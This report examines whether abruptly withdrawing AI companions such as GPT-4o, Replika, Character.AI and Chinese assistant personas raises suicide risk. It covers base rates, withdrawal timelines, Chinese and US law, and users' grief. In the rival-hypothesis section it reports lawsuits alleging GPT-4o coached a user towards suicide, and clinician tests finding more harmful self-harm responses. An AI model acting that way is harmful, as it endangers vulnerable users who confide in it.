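# Suicide and crisis risk when AI companions are abruptly withdrawn

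## AI companion withdrawal and how suicide risk is measured

An AI companion is a chatbot, or a persona on a general assistant such as ChatGPT, that a user treats as a friend, partner or confidant. Millions of people have one. Since 2023, companies have closed companion apps, replaced the models that produce the replies and switched off features, sometimes at a few days' notice. Many users grieve afterwards, and some users and researchers fear that a few will die by suicide.

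Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, says GPT-4o, then a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, talked him out of a suicide attempt on the night he first used it. He also credits it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. He started crying when he learned that OpenAI would retire the model in February 2026, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved Too Much*, a Wall Street Journal report that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who has her own AI persona, told the Journal that removing GPT-4o could lead to suicides.

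These sources do not establish whether taking a companion away causes suicidal crises or only distress. Estrella reportedly reacted with tears and anger, and Lampret was making a prediction. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists suicide among the possible effects when a company ends support for a companion product, but only as a hypothesis for others to test.

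### Companions and the ways of losing one

Knox and colleagues count any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended. This broad definition makes the people at risk hard to count, because signing up for ChatGPT, unlike installing a dedicated app such as Replika, doesn't show that someone wants a companion. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit forum, nonetheless found users describing model updates in the language of bereavement. The closest available figure to a count comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that this figure may change materially as its methods change.

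A withdrawal is any event that ends or sharply changes a user's access to a companion without the user choosing it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) uses a broader term, discontinuation, which also includes users deleting the app themselves. It is better to treat those cases separately, because users who ended the relationship themselves showed greater closure in the forum posts the researchers read.

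| Kind of withdrawal | How final it is | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Service shutdown: the company closes the whole app | Permanent, unless someone rebuilds it | Any chats the user saved in time |
| Model retirement: the company removes one model from a service that continues | Usually permanent for that model in that service | The account, and usually a newer model |
| Feature removal: the company takes away romance, memory or another function | Reversible if the company relents | The companion, with altered behaviour |
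| Age ban: the company bars younger users | Temporary in principle, until the user is old enough | Whatever the company leaves open to minors |
| Loss of a device or account | Often reversible | Whatever the user can recover or backed up |

How final a withdrawal feels depends partly on what the user believes. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after protests, so when it removed the model a second time, users had some reason to hope it would return. OpenAI (2026) also said in its notice of the second removal that the model would stay for the time being in the API, which outside developers use, so it still existed after leaving ChatGPT.

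Psychologists call a loss ambiguous when it has no clear finality and the lost one seems both present and gone. Model retirement and feature removal fit this description better than a shutdown does, because the app still opens and something still answers under the old name. In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a viewpoint article on AI in mental health care, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) call a system in this condition "zombie AI". Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought the change was reversible tended to keep trying to repair the companion, while those who thought it was final tended to look back and move on. This pattern is only approximate, since their overview also lists repeated repair attempts for one group that regarded the loss as permanent.

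How much notice users get is separate from whether the withdrawal is permanent. Kelly and colleagues point out that a company can plan a change for months and still not warn users, who then experience it as abruptly as a server failure. A staged transition, by contrast, spreads the withdrawal over time, with notice, reduced access, data export or a replacement. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reported that when new Chinese rules took effect in July 2026, Alibaba's Qwen closed its companion feature at once, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app.

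### From distress to death

Distress is the broadest outcome and the easiest to observe. Li Linlin, a Chinese user, cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend of two years without a chance to say goodbye, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Grief is a narrower outcome, the emotional reaction to losing an attachment. Kelly and colleagues distinguish it from dependency, which is reliance on the system for support or daily coping, and from addiction-like use, in which a person is preoccupied with the system, cannot control their use and feels distress when cutting down. Any of these can be severe without the person thinking of suicide.

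Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. It is far more common than attempts, and attempts are far more common than deaths. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and substance use services, estimated that 13.9 million American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025, 4.9 million made a plan and 2.3 million attempted suicide. For the year before, CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* gives 14.3 million adults with serious thoughts, 2.2 million with an attempt and 48,824 deaths. That works out at roughly 290 adults with serious thoughts, and 45 with an attempt, for every death. (The ratios are slightly off, because the deaths cover all ages.)

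These gaps are too wide to infer one outcome from another. Suppose a survey found that suicidal ideation rose by half after a shutdown. Deaths might rise by much less, because people who have suicidal thoughts because of the shutdown might act on them much less often than people who have them for other reasons. Losing a companion might also lead a few people who already had suicidal thoughts to attempt suicide, and a survey of ideation would show no change because those people were already counted.

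### Base rates, added risk and confounding

Some users of any large service will die by suicide in the weeks after a withdrawal, as some do in any other period. The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a group without the event under study. Only a suicide rate above the base rate is evidence that the withdrawal had an effect.

*Suicide Deaths*, from the US health policy organisation KFF, puts the age-adjusted US suicide rate for 2024 at 13.7 per 100,000 people a year, or about one death per 100,000 in any four weeks. If, hypothetically, losing an AI companion doubled the risk for four weeks, the relative risk (how many times more likely the outcome becomes) would be 2, and the absolute increase (how many extra cases that makes) would be about one death per 100,000 people. The same doubling in a group that started at ten times the general rate would mean ten or eleven extra deaths per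 100,000, so a headline that suicide risk "doubled" would be true of both groups.

Acute risk, as distinct from long-term risk, is a raised chance of suicidal behaviour in the hours to weeks after an event. If the suicide rate doubles for four weeks and then returns to normal, the yearly total rises by 8%, from 13.7 to about 14.8. A study that counted deaths by the year could easily miss that increase.

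Nobody knows the base rate for people attached to AI companions. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. This is a rate of conversations per week among all users, so it can't stand beside SAMHSA's yearly survey, and OpenAI says that small differences in method move such rare figures a good deal. The difficulty is practical as well as statistical. Crisis routing, which means detecting a person at risk and connecting them to a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted contact, depends on the same kind of detection. (In the United States the crisis line is 988, which people can call or text at any hour.)

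People attached to an AI companion probably differ from the general population even before they lose it. Jaime Banks, a communications researcher at Syracuse University, gathered accounts from users of the app Soulmate as it closed in 2023. Many told her they had come to it after loss or isolation, according to *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, a Nature article republished by Scientific American. Isolation could lead a person both to a companion and towards suicide. Epidemiologists call this confounding, where a third factor creates or hides a link between two others. The problem is worse when a company withdraws a companion because of harm. Character.AI, a companion platform, barred minors from open-ended chat after a teenage user's suicide, so any study of that ban would involve a group people were already worried about.

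A case-crossover study compares the hours or days before a person's suicide attempt with an earlier, uneventful period in the same person's life. This controls for factors that stay constant, such as childhood history, diagnosis and temperament, but it controls less effectively for other things that changed on the day. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February, the day before Valentine's Day, and many users with romantic companions took the timing as a cruel joke. A rise in crises that weekend could come from the retirement or the holiday, and comparing each user with an ordinary week in January would not separate the two effects.

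Suicidal behaviour can also increase after people are exposed to another person's suicide or to reports of it, an effect called contagion. If news of one suicide spread through a forum of grieving users and more suicides followed, the withdrawal might have caused all of them, only the first, or none. Postvention is organised support for people affected by a suicide. It aims to ease their grief and prevent further suicides.

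### Direct and indirect evidence

The most direct evidence would compare suicide attempts and deaths among users who lost a companion with those among similar users who kept theirs. A company knows who lost access, but it would need health and death records to learn what happened to them. Measurements of users' distress before and after a change rank next, followed by users' own accounts and reports of individual deaths. Reports of deaths concern the outcome that matters most, but a single death has no comparison group.

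Even the direct evidence is limited. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests over GPT-4o, describes the existing research as small and mostly about dedicated apps and discontinued robots, with much less on the loss of one model within a service that continues. Rose Guingrich, a psychology researcher at Princeton, told Nature that surveys of companion users are prone to bias because respondents select themselves. Forum archives are also incomplete. Poonsiriwong and colleagues retrieved 830,448 Reddit posts but could analyse only 307,717 because the rest were deleted, removed or empty. If moderators take down posts about suicide more readily than posts about bugs, the archive underrepresents the posts most relevant to suicide risk.

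Direct studies of AI companion withdrawal mostly measure outcomes other than suicide. Indirect evidence comes from people who suffered a comparable loss, when a partner left or died or when a therapist or support service stopped. Researchers have studied suicide itself in those groups, with large numbers and proper comparisons.

Using the indirect evidence requires an assumption about how similar other losses are to losing an AI companion. Kelly and colleagues use the end of psychotherapy as a model but concede that the two are not equivalent, since a therapist ideally negotiates the ending and has duties towards the client, while a company just stops the service. Losing an AI companion may hurt most users less than losing a human partner would, but the human loss may not be an upper limit for everyone. A widow usually gets condolences, whereas Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at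 Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that society does not recognise the grief of people who lose an AI agent. For someone with few other contacts, the comparison with losing a partner could overstate or understate the harm.

### The rival hypothesis

A companion may endanger its user, in which case withdrawing it would lower suicide risk. This rival hypothesis centres on GPT-4o, the model Estrella credits with saving him. In early 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who died by suicide, attempted it, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. A mother who sued in January alleges that GPT-4o coached her son towards suicide. People briefed on the model's retirement told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI dropped it partly because the company had trouble containing its potential for harm.

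Lawsuits are allegations, and 13 of them are limited evidence about a service of that size. OpenAI's own tests are more systematic. Clinicians recruited by the company compared the models' answers in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and found that the newer GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. This makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the clinicians graded text, and a user who has just lost a trusted confidant may not bring a crisis to its replacement.

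Knox and colleagues define harm from an AI companion by asking whether people end up worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed version. Withdrawing a companion should be judged by the same kind of comparison. Retiring a dangerous model overnight might save lives compared with keeping it available, but it might still lead to more deaths than retiring it with three months' notice and a working route to help.

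Both hypotheses can therefore be true of one event. Among the same 100,000 people at the general American rate, withdrawal might double the suicide risk for four weeks, then leave it 10% lower for the rest of the year because a harmful influence has gone. About 13.5 of them would die by suicide that year instead of 13.7. A study would find a doubling if it covered only the first month, but a slight benefit if it covered the whole year.

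## How AI companions have been withdrawn since 2023, and what the law requires

Companies that withdrew a companion have given users anywhere from no warning to 27 days' notice. Character.AI gave the longest notice, to its under-18 users in 2025, and also gradually reduced their daily limits and listed places to find support. Replika gave its users no warning in 2023, and volunteers posted the crisis hotlines.

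| Withdrawal | Reason given | Notice | What users kept | Replacement | Crisis support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika removes erotic roleplay, February 2023 | Unfiltered chat was not safe for everyone | None | The companion, with altered behaviour | None at first; the old version returned in March for earlier users | Forum moderators posted hotlines |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | Regulators' concerns and reports of suicidal teenagers | 27 days, with daily limits | Old chats, to read or download | Tools for making videos, stories and images | Resource lists and two outside partners |
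| OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Few users still chose it | 15 days | Account and past chats | Newer models with adjustable warmth | None in the notice; ChatGPT has a general helpline message |
| Alibaba removes Qwen's personas, July 2026 | Uncertainty over new rules | About 5 to 7 days | Whatever they had copied beforehand | None reported | None reported |
| ByteDance removes Doubao's personas, July 2026 | Uncertainty over new rules | About 10 to 12 days | A read-only archive for three months | A sister app, starting from scratch | None reported |
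| Character.AI files for bankruptcy, October 2026 | Legal costs and lack of profit | No closing date; sale pending | Full service for now | A new owner, for adults only | A link to support resources |

### Replika and Soulmate, 2023

In early February 2023, users of the companion app Replika found that their companions, which had previously joined eagerly in sexual conversations, now abruptly changed the subject. Replika's developer, Luka, published no announcement or patch notes about the change, according to PC Gamer. Some affected users considered themselves married to their companions, Tong reported for Reuters in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*.

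It is not entirely clear why Replika removed the feature. On 3 February Italy's data protection authority told Replika to stop processing Italians' data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Report 2670*, a copy of a Vice article. The order may have prompted the change, but it applied only to Italians, and users elsewhere lost the feature too. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, gave safety as the reason, The Decoder reported. She said models had become so powerful that it was hard to keep chat unfiltered and also make it "really safe for everyone".

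For a while, users could not tell whether the feature was gone. When Vice tested Replika on a Tuesday, the companion mostly deflected, but the next day it suggested making out. Some subscribers reported getting refunds. 404 Media later recalled that moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit had posted crisis hotlines. This is the only crisis support on record, and it came from volunteers who had no way of knowing which users were at risk.

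In March Luka partly reversed the decision. Only users who had signed up before 1 February could roll their companion back to an earlier version, which Luka still had. Kuyda wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were", according to TweakTown's *Erotic roleplay AI chatbot users get sexually charged conversations back*. Luka later launched a separate app, Blush, for romantic roleplay.

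Soulmate, the app whose users Jaime Banks studied, closed altogether the same year, so its users could not wait for a rollback as Replika's could.

### GPT-4o, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but reversed the removal because subscribers protested. In its notice of the second removal, OpenAI explained that these subscribers had said they needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

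OpenAI published that notice on 29 January 2026, and it took effect 15 days later, on 13 February. The company attributed the decision to low use, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. If that percentage includes free users, who could not choose the model, the share among subscribers was higher. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal about concerns over harm, which OpenAI did not mention.

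Users kept their accounts and their conversations, which continued with a newer model. They could also export their chat history, though OpenAI says an export can take up to seven days to arrive and the download link expires after 24 hours. The spoken version of ChatGPT did not change. It runs on a different model with a similar base to GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Someone who used both text and voice could therefore lose the companion in text and still hear something like it.

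OpenAI offered GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as replacements, having adjusted them in response to the complaints. Users could pick a "Friendly" style and turn warmth and enthusiasm up or down. But OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o, so a user who had rebuilt a GPT-4o companion on GPT-5.1 would have lost it twice in a month.

In announcing GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI acknowledged that losing the model would "feel frustrating for some users", but the notice included no crisis line or other support. ChatGPT has a general message, which OpenAI describes as "a gentle check-in", that points people to helplines. Such protection can continue after a model is retired because the service is still running, but it ends when a company closes the whole app.

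### Character.AI's ban on chat for minors, 2025

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI, a platform where anyone can create a chatbot character, announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that until then they would be limited to two hours of chat a day, and that this limit would fall over the following weeks. Users had less than four weeks' notice, although Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025) described it as months. The ban also applied outside the United States, and Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, gives the same date.

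The company acted under political pressure and after news reports of teenagers who had become suicidal following long use, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. It announced the decision in the app, on its blog and help centre, and on Reddit and Discord. It also consulted teenagers through the nonprofit ConnectSafely on how to word the announcement without sounding condescending, and apologised to them in a letter.

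Teenagers had time to download their chats, and after the ban they could still read old ones and generate images, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Character.AI promised to replace open-ended chat with ways to make videos, stories and streams with the same characters. Teenagers could therefore still see a character but no longer confide in it, which is closer to an ambiguous loss than to a definite ending.

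This withdrawal also came with the most crisis support. Character.AI gave teenagers lists of other forums and mental health resources, and it worked with two organisations, Koko and ThroughLine, to help users at risk find support offline. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for families, still thought these measures inadequate, and told KQED that the company should have weaned users off more gradually and connected those in distress to clinicians. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at UC Berkeley, supported the ban but feared that some teenagers might harm themselves if they detached too quickly, and she asked California's health department to warn parents.

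The California Department of Public Health published *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025) on 24 November, the day before the cut-off. The notice directed families to 988 and to two free state-backed services, BrightLife Kids and Soluna, which offer coaching and have crisis protocols. Officials wrote that some young people might feel "disruption or uncertainty", and that experts were still assessing the effects on mental health. One day's warning gave parents and schools little time to prepare, especially as many parents did not know that their children used chatbots.

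Researchers studying this ban will also struggle to establish who lost access. EMARKETER reported that, when the ban was announced, Character.AI was judging users' ages by the type of character they chose to chat with and was still introducing a fuller age-checking system. Some minors probably kept their companions and some adults probably lost theirs, which would make any comparison between minors and adults less clear.

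### Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, 2026

China's largest AI assistants let users build their own personas, and many users treated these as partners or friends. Tencent removed this feature from its assistant, Yuanbao, on 30 June 2026. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao followed in July.

Sources disagree about when ByteDance and Alibaba announced the removal of their human-like AI agent features, and so about how much warning users had. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) says both companies published notices on 3 June and set the removal for 15 July, which would have given users six weeks' warning. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* dates the notices to early July, ten days before the closures. The early July date is much more likely. Lv's article appeared on 6 July and reports the notices and users' anger as news,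 so "June 3" is probably an error for 3 July.

The closing dates are easier to reconcile. Alibaba switched off Qwen's humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its wider agent services on 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone*. Lv seems to have reported only the later date. Users of Qwen's personas therefore had roughly five to seven days' warning, and users of Doubao's had ten to twelve. Just Security's statement that the platforms shut the personas down "almost overnight" is an exaggeration by its own count of days, though a week is short notice for ending a relationship that some users had kept up for two years.

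The two companies differed more in what happened afterwards. Qwen's users lost their agents' settings and previous conversations at the shutdown. Doubao's personas stopped replying on 15 July, but users could still read and save their settings and conversations until 15 October, when ByteDance made them unavailable in the app. ByteDance directed users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app, where they had to build a new persona without the old one's accumulated memory.

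Nobody has published the number of people affected. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May 2026 and Qwen had 167 million, but most of those users may never have had a companion. In 2024, when Doubao had 26 million monthly users, ByteDance counted more than 8 million user-built agents on the app. The agent count includes agents built for any purpose, and one person could build several. Without a better count of users who had companions, researchers could not calculate a suicide rate even from a complete list of suicides after the closures.

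Both companies blamed uncertainty about new Chinese rules on emotional AI, which took effect on 15 July. The government had published these rules 96 days earlier, on 10 April, but users heard about the closures only in the last two weeks of that period. Kelly and colleagues described this gap between planning a change and announcing it. The companies had some excuse, because the government had not yet issued the detailed standards they would need to follow. Critics online suggested that if the worry was about minors, the companies could check users' identities or charge for access instead of closing.

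### Character.AI's bankruptcy, 2026

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, cited high legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about litigation, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*. The platform then had about 12 million monthly users, at least 2 million of them children, even though children could no longer hold open-ended chats.

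Character.ai's bankruptcy has not yet led to any withdrawal, but it left users unsure for weeks whether they would lose their companions. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the service was running normally and that it hoped to find a buyer, but would wind the platform down if no suitable bid came. It reminded users that they could export their data and linked to a page of support resources. It said it intended to tell paying subscribers in advance about changes to paid features, but gave no date for a possible closure and did not commit to a minimum notice period.

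At first the only committed bidder was Disney, which offered $20 million to license some of the technology but did not want the users' chats. A bid for the platform itself came later. The court set a bid deadline of 24 November and an auction date of 1 December, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A company called Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of over $32 million. It plans to keep the platform running and let existing users keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

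Minors' accounts and data will not pass to the buyer, and Character.AI did not explain in its announcement what will happen to them. Teenagers who lost open-ended chat in 2025 could still read their old conversations, but they may now lose those too unless the company makes another arrangement. The sale is due to close around 31 December, which gives them about four weeks from the announcement to download their conversations.

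Regulators treated the chats mainly as a privacy problem. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for handling user data, but Character.ai's standard sale contract omitted all of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the agreement Smirks and Pangs signed in November depended on moving the chats without asking users again. Asking each user for consent would better protect their privacy, but users who missed the message might find that their companion had forgotten them. The new owner could be allowed to hold the chats for a fixed period while users decided, and to use them only to run the service.

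### What China's Interim Measures require

The rules behind the Chinese closures are the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services. They cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Work assistants, customer service and question-answering tools are exempt if they involve no such interaction. The Measures ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors, so Alibaba and ByteDance went further than required when they removed personas for everyone.

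Four articles bear on the end of a service. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, gives their wording.

Article 10 makes providers responsible for safety throughout a service's life, from launch through upgrades to termination. A provider must define the safety requirements for each stage. Because upgrades are included, the duty could apply when a company replaces the model behind a companion as well as when it closes the app. But the provider decides what those requirements are, and the article does not require a gradual withdrawal, a farewell period or a crisis line.

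Article 13 more specifically requires the provider to promptly produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help if the user shows extreme emotional swings. If a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in with assistance and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, whose details Article 12 requires providers to collect at registration. This form of crisis routing applies while the company is providing the service. A company that gives three months' notice has that time to detect users in danger, but once the companion stops replying, there are no more conversations in which it could detect them.

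Article 20 requires a provider to tell users before it stops the service. It sets no minimum notice period, so a day's notice would seem to satisfy it. A provider that cannot give advance notice need only publish an announcement promptly. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), describes the article as applying when a provider ceases a service "entirely". On that reading, a company that removed one feature or one model from a companion app might not have to notify its users.

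Article 16 requires providers to let users copy and delete their interaction data, including past chats. The Next Web reported that the Measures give users no right to take their data with them. That is wrong if it refers only to chat records, but it is consistent with Article 16 if it refers to moving the companion to another app. Nothing in the article requires a company to export the persona's settings and memory in a form another app could load, or requires another app to accept them. The article also doesn't specify how long a company must keep chats available after closing.

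The companies' practice fits this narrower right. Lv reported that both told users they could save conversations through screenshots or exports, although one user complained on the social network Weibo that there was no easy way to export a chat history. Someone with a year of daily messages might need longer than the week Qwen allowed to copy them by hand.

The Measures did little for people who lost companions that summer, partly because the rules did not take effect until 15 July. Tencent had removed Yuanbao's personas two weeks earlier and Alibaba had switched off Qwen's on 10 July, so neither company yet owed its users notice under Article 20 or copies under Article 16. Doubao's personas stopped on the day the rules took effect.

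Some provisions could make sudden withdrawals more common. Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a major safety risk to take measures such as restricting functions or suspending the service. Regulators can order a provider to stop the service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the case is serious. They can also fine it up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation has harmed someone's life or health. These fines are small for Alibaba or ByteDance, but an order to stop would cut off every user. The Measures also require a safety assessment when a company launches a service, adds features or makes major technical changes, but they don't list closing a service as a trigger.

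Just Security broadly supports China's focus on emotional dependency but acknowledges that strict rules can push platforms into blunt decisions that hurt the people who rely on them. It also notes that smaller companion apps kept running. Some users may have moved to them, which would make the loss easier but might leave those users with weaker protection.

### American state laws

US state laws mainly regulate what a chatbot does during a conversation. California's SB 243, signed in 2025, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must have protocols against producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must remind users known to be minors every three hours to take a break. New York's S3008C focuses on detecting suicidal ideation, referring users to crisis services and reminding them that they are talking to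 a computer.

Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, which take effect on 1 January 2027, deal with suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation. They also restrict some manipulative tactics aimed at minors, including messages in which a chatbot acts as though the user were abandoning it. As Just Security describes them, neither these laws nor those in California and New York deal with a company actually withdrawing a companion. Its accounts of the California and New York laws include no duty to give notice of a shutdown, export chats or arrange a transition.

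The crisis duties in these laws could still help during a notice period, as Article 13 could in China. If a user told a companion they could not go on after it closed, New York's rule would require a referral to crisis services. But the companion could not refer a user who fell into crisis a week after the closure.

California's law might also help show whether withdrawals cause crises. Platforms will have to submit data on their suicide-prevention protocols and how often they refer users to help, and the California Department of Public Health will review it. If platforms reported referrals by week, researchers could see whether referrals rose between the announcement of a closure and the closure itself, but not what happened afterward.

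Federal regulators have done less. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. According to Just Security, nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action. Bankruptcy law has so far done more to slow a possible shutdown. Under it, Character.AI had to follow a public timetable, and interested parties could file objections with the court. But the process exists to get a good price for the company's assets, and users kept their companions because someone wanted to buy the platform.

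### What companies promise

Where the law sets no minimum notice, users depend on what companies volunteer. OpenAI has promised to "always be clear about what's changing and when", and to give advance notice before it retires models from the API. Character.AI told subscribers that it intended to warn them. Neither company said how many days' notice it would give.

OpenAI could probably have given individual users more time with GPT-4o. Organisations on its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans kept the model in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after other users lost it, and OpenAI was still running it for the API. Keeping it available for a few more weeks to people who were attached to it would, however, have cost money and prolonged any harm it was doing.

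## What users say after losing a companion

People who lose an AI companion often describe the loss as a death or a breakup, and some repeatedly try to bring the companion back. Researchers know this mainly from users who answered an appeal or posted on a forum. These accounts show how painful the loss can be, but not how many users it hurts or how many become suicidal. Only one of the forum studies below set out to measure suicidal expression.

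### Soulmate users in the app's last days

For *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Jaime Banks asked 58 Soulmate users open-ended questions in the days before and after the app closed. Banks had posted a request for volunteers after seeing users discuss the coming shutdown online, Scientific American reported. Most of them described the loss as a death, metaphorical or literal. They knew the companion wasn't a person. Banks summed up their view as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are".

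A few users were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught, according to Syracuse University. One man, referred to as Mike, said he felt he was losing the love of his life and hoped his companion, Anne, could come back.

Futurism reported that users had about a week between learning of the closure and losing access. In that time they said goodbye, and often worked out with their companions how to handle the ending. Most saved the persona so they could recreate it on another platform. Some posted digital memorials on Reddit or commissioned portraits of their companions.

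How much the week helped users depended on what they took the companion to be. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, which draws on Banks's findings, explains that users who thought the companion was portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it existed only in the app mourned an irrevocable death. Users who believe a persona can be moved need time to copy it, while the others can only use the time to say goodbye.

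Banks asked only about the days around the shutdown, so the answers don't show whether the recreated companions were any comfort later. They may not have been. *I tell him everything that I do*, a forum study by Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, describes a Replika user who recreated a companion on four other apps and found that none met expectations.

### Why some users keep trying to repair the companion

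Poonsiriwong and colleagues, at the MIT Media Lab, studied posts from five Reddit forums, including those for Character.AI and Replika. They used a language model to pick out, from 307,717 usable posts, 86,551 that might concern the end or disruption of a relationship with a companion. They then read about 800 themselves, stopping when two rounds in a row found nothing new.

The 86,551 posts are candidates, so the number is not a count of losses. In a test on 500 posts, the model flagged 68, and the researchers agreed with 41 of those flags. It then flagged 28% of the full archive, about twice the share in the test. About 84% of the flagged posts came from the Character.AI forum, so that platform would dominate any total.

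The researchers used grounded theory, which builds an explanation from the material instead of testing one chosen beforehand. Their explanation starts from a distinction many users drew between the companion and the company's system. One user wrote that their companion had started on GPT and was now "running in Kindroid", another app. People who think this way can believe the companion is intact and the company is holding it captive. Some described companions as "trapped behind the Safety Layer".

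Users' reactions depended partly on how human they took the companion to be. Those who gave it a personal name and called it a partner or soulmate wrote of heartbreak, while those who treated it as a tool mostly complained about poor service. Reactions also depended on how users explained the change. Those who blamed the company looked for ways around its restrictions, while those who thought the companion itself had changed tended to look back on the relationship.

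The last judgement was whether the loss was final, and users who thought it could be reversed kept trying to repair their companions. One user fed archived conversations and letters into the system and watched the companion "glitch, and die again". This user recognised the pattern and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain".

The psychologist Pauline Boss's idea of ambiguous loss helps explain why uncertainty might be worse than a definite ending. To grieve, a person has to acknowledge that something has ended, which is hard while a repair still seems possible.

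Poonsiriwong and colleagues also draw on Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut's Dual Process Model, in which bereaved people adapt by moving back and forth between confronting the loss and attending to the rest of life. A user who spends every evening rebuilding the companion neglects the second part. The researchers are warier of the continuing bonds theory, which holds that mourners can benefit from keeping a tie to the dead through mementos, because they worry that keeping a tie to a lost chatbot would feed rumination and dependence. The personas that Soulmate users saved could have served as keepsakes or as material for the next repair attempt.

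The evidence for this repair loop is weaker than the theory behind it. Users who believe in a fix have a reason to post and ask for one, while those who have given up may not post at all. The researchers acknowledge that users made their beliefs about finality explicit when asking for help, but that they often had to infer these beliefs from reflective posts. Their overview table lists repair attempts even for the two patterns in which users ended the relationship themselves. Each post also captures only one moment, so the cause could run the other way, with desperation leading users to keep hoping.

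A companion that changes can also hurt users again. Henriksen and colleagues coded 111 posts from the main Replika forum, with 4,401 comments, and found that users called a Replika's behaviour after an update "Post Update Blues". Some companions forgot names or broke up with their users. One professed its love and then started talking about divorce. For these users, keeping access meant more rejections as well as more hope. The sample probably leans towards upsetting episodes, because about half of the posts the researchers drew on were the forum's most popular of 2023, the year Replika removed erotic roleplay. The researchers also reworded quotations to protect privacy, so the exact phrasing is not reliable evidence.

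Sometimes a companion changes without a model update, so the user has no specific date for the loss. *My Boyfriend is AI* found that 22% of discussions about models included reports of a companion's personality drifting within a single model version.

### Grief that other people dismiss

Kenneth Doka, who studies bereavement, uses the term disenfranchised grief for grief over a loss that society doesn't regard as legitimate. It differs from ambiguous loss, which concerns the mourner's own uncertainty, so a user can suffer one without the other. Soulmate's shutdown was final, for instance, but its users might still have had nobody to tell.

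Anna Hollis, a doctoral researcher at Queen's University Belfast, applied the idea to the case of Andrea, an autistic businesswoman who had lost her Replika companion, Xander, to a software update after six months together. Hollis and Andrea corresponded from May to October 2025. One case can't show how common such grief is, but none of the forum studies stayed in touch with the same person for months, as Hollis did.

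Banks, too, warned that without recognition "people may be going through deep grief with no support". Many Soulmate users supported each other in forums. Those who kept the relationship private and didn't use a forum would have had less help. That is risky because friends who never knew about a companion have no reason to check on its user after a shutdown.

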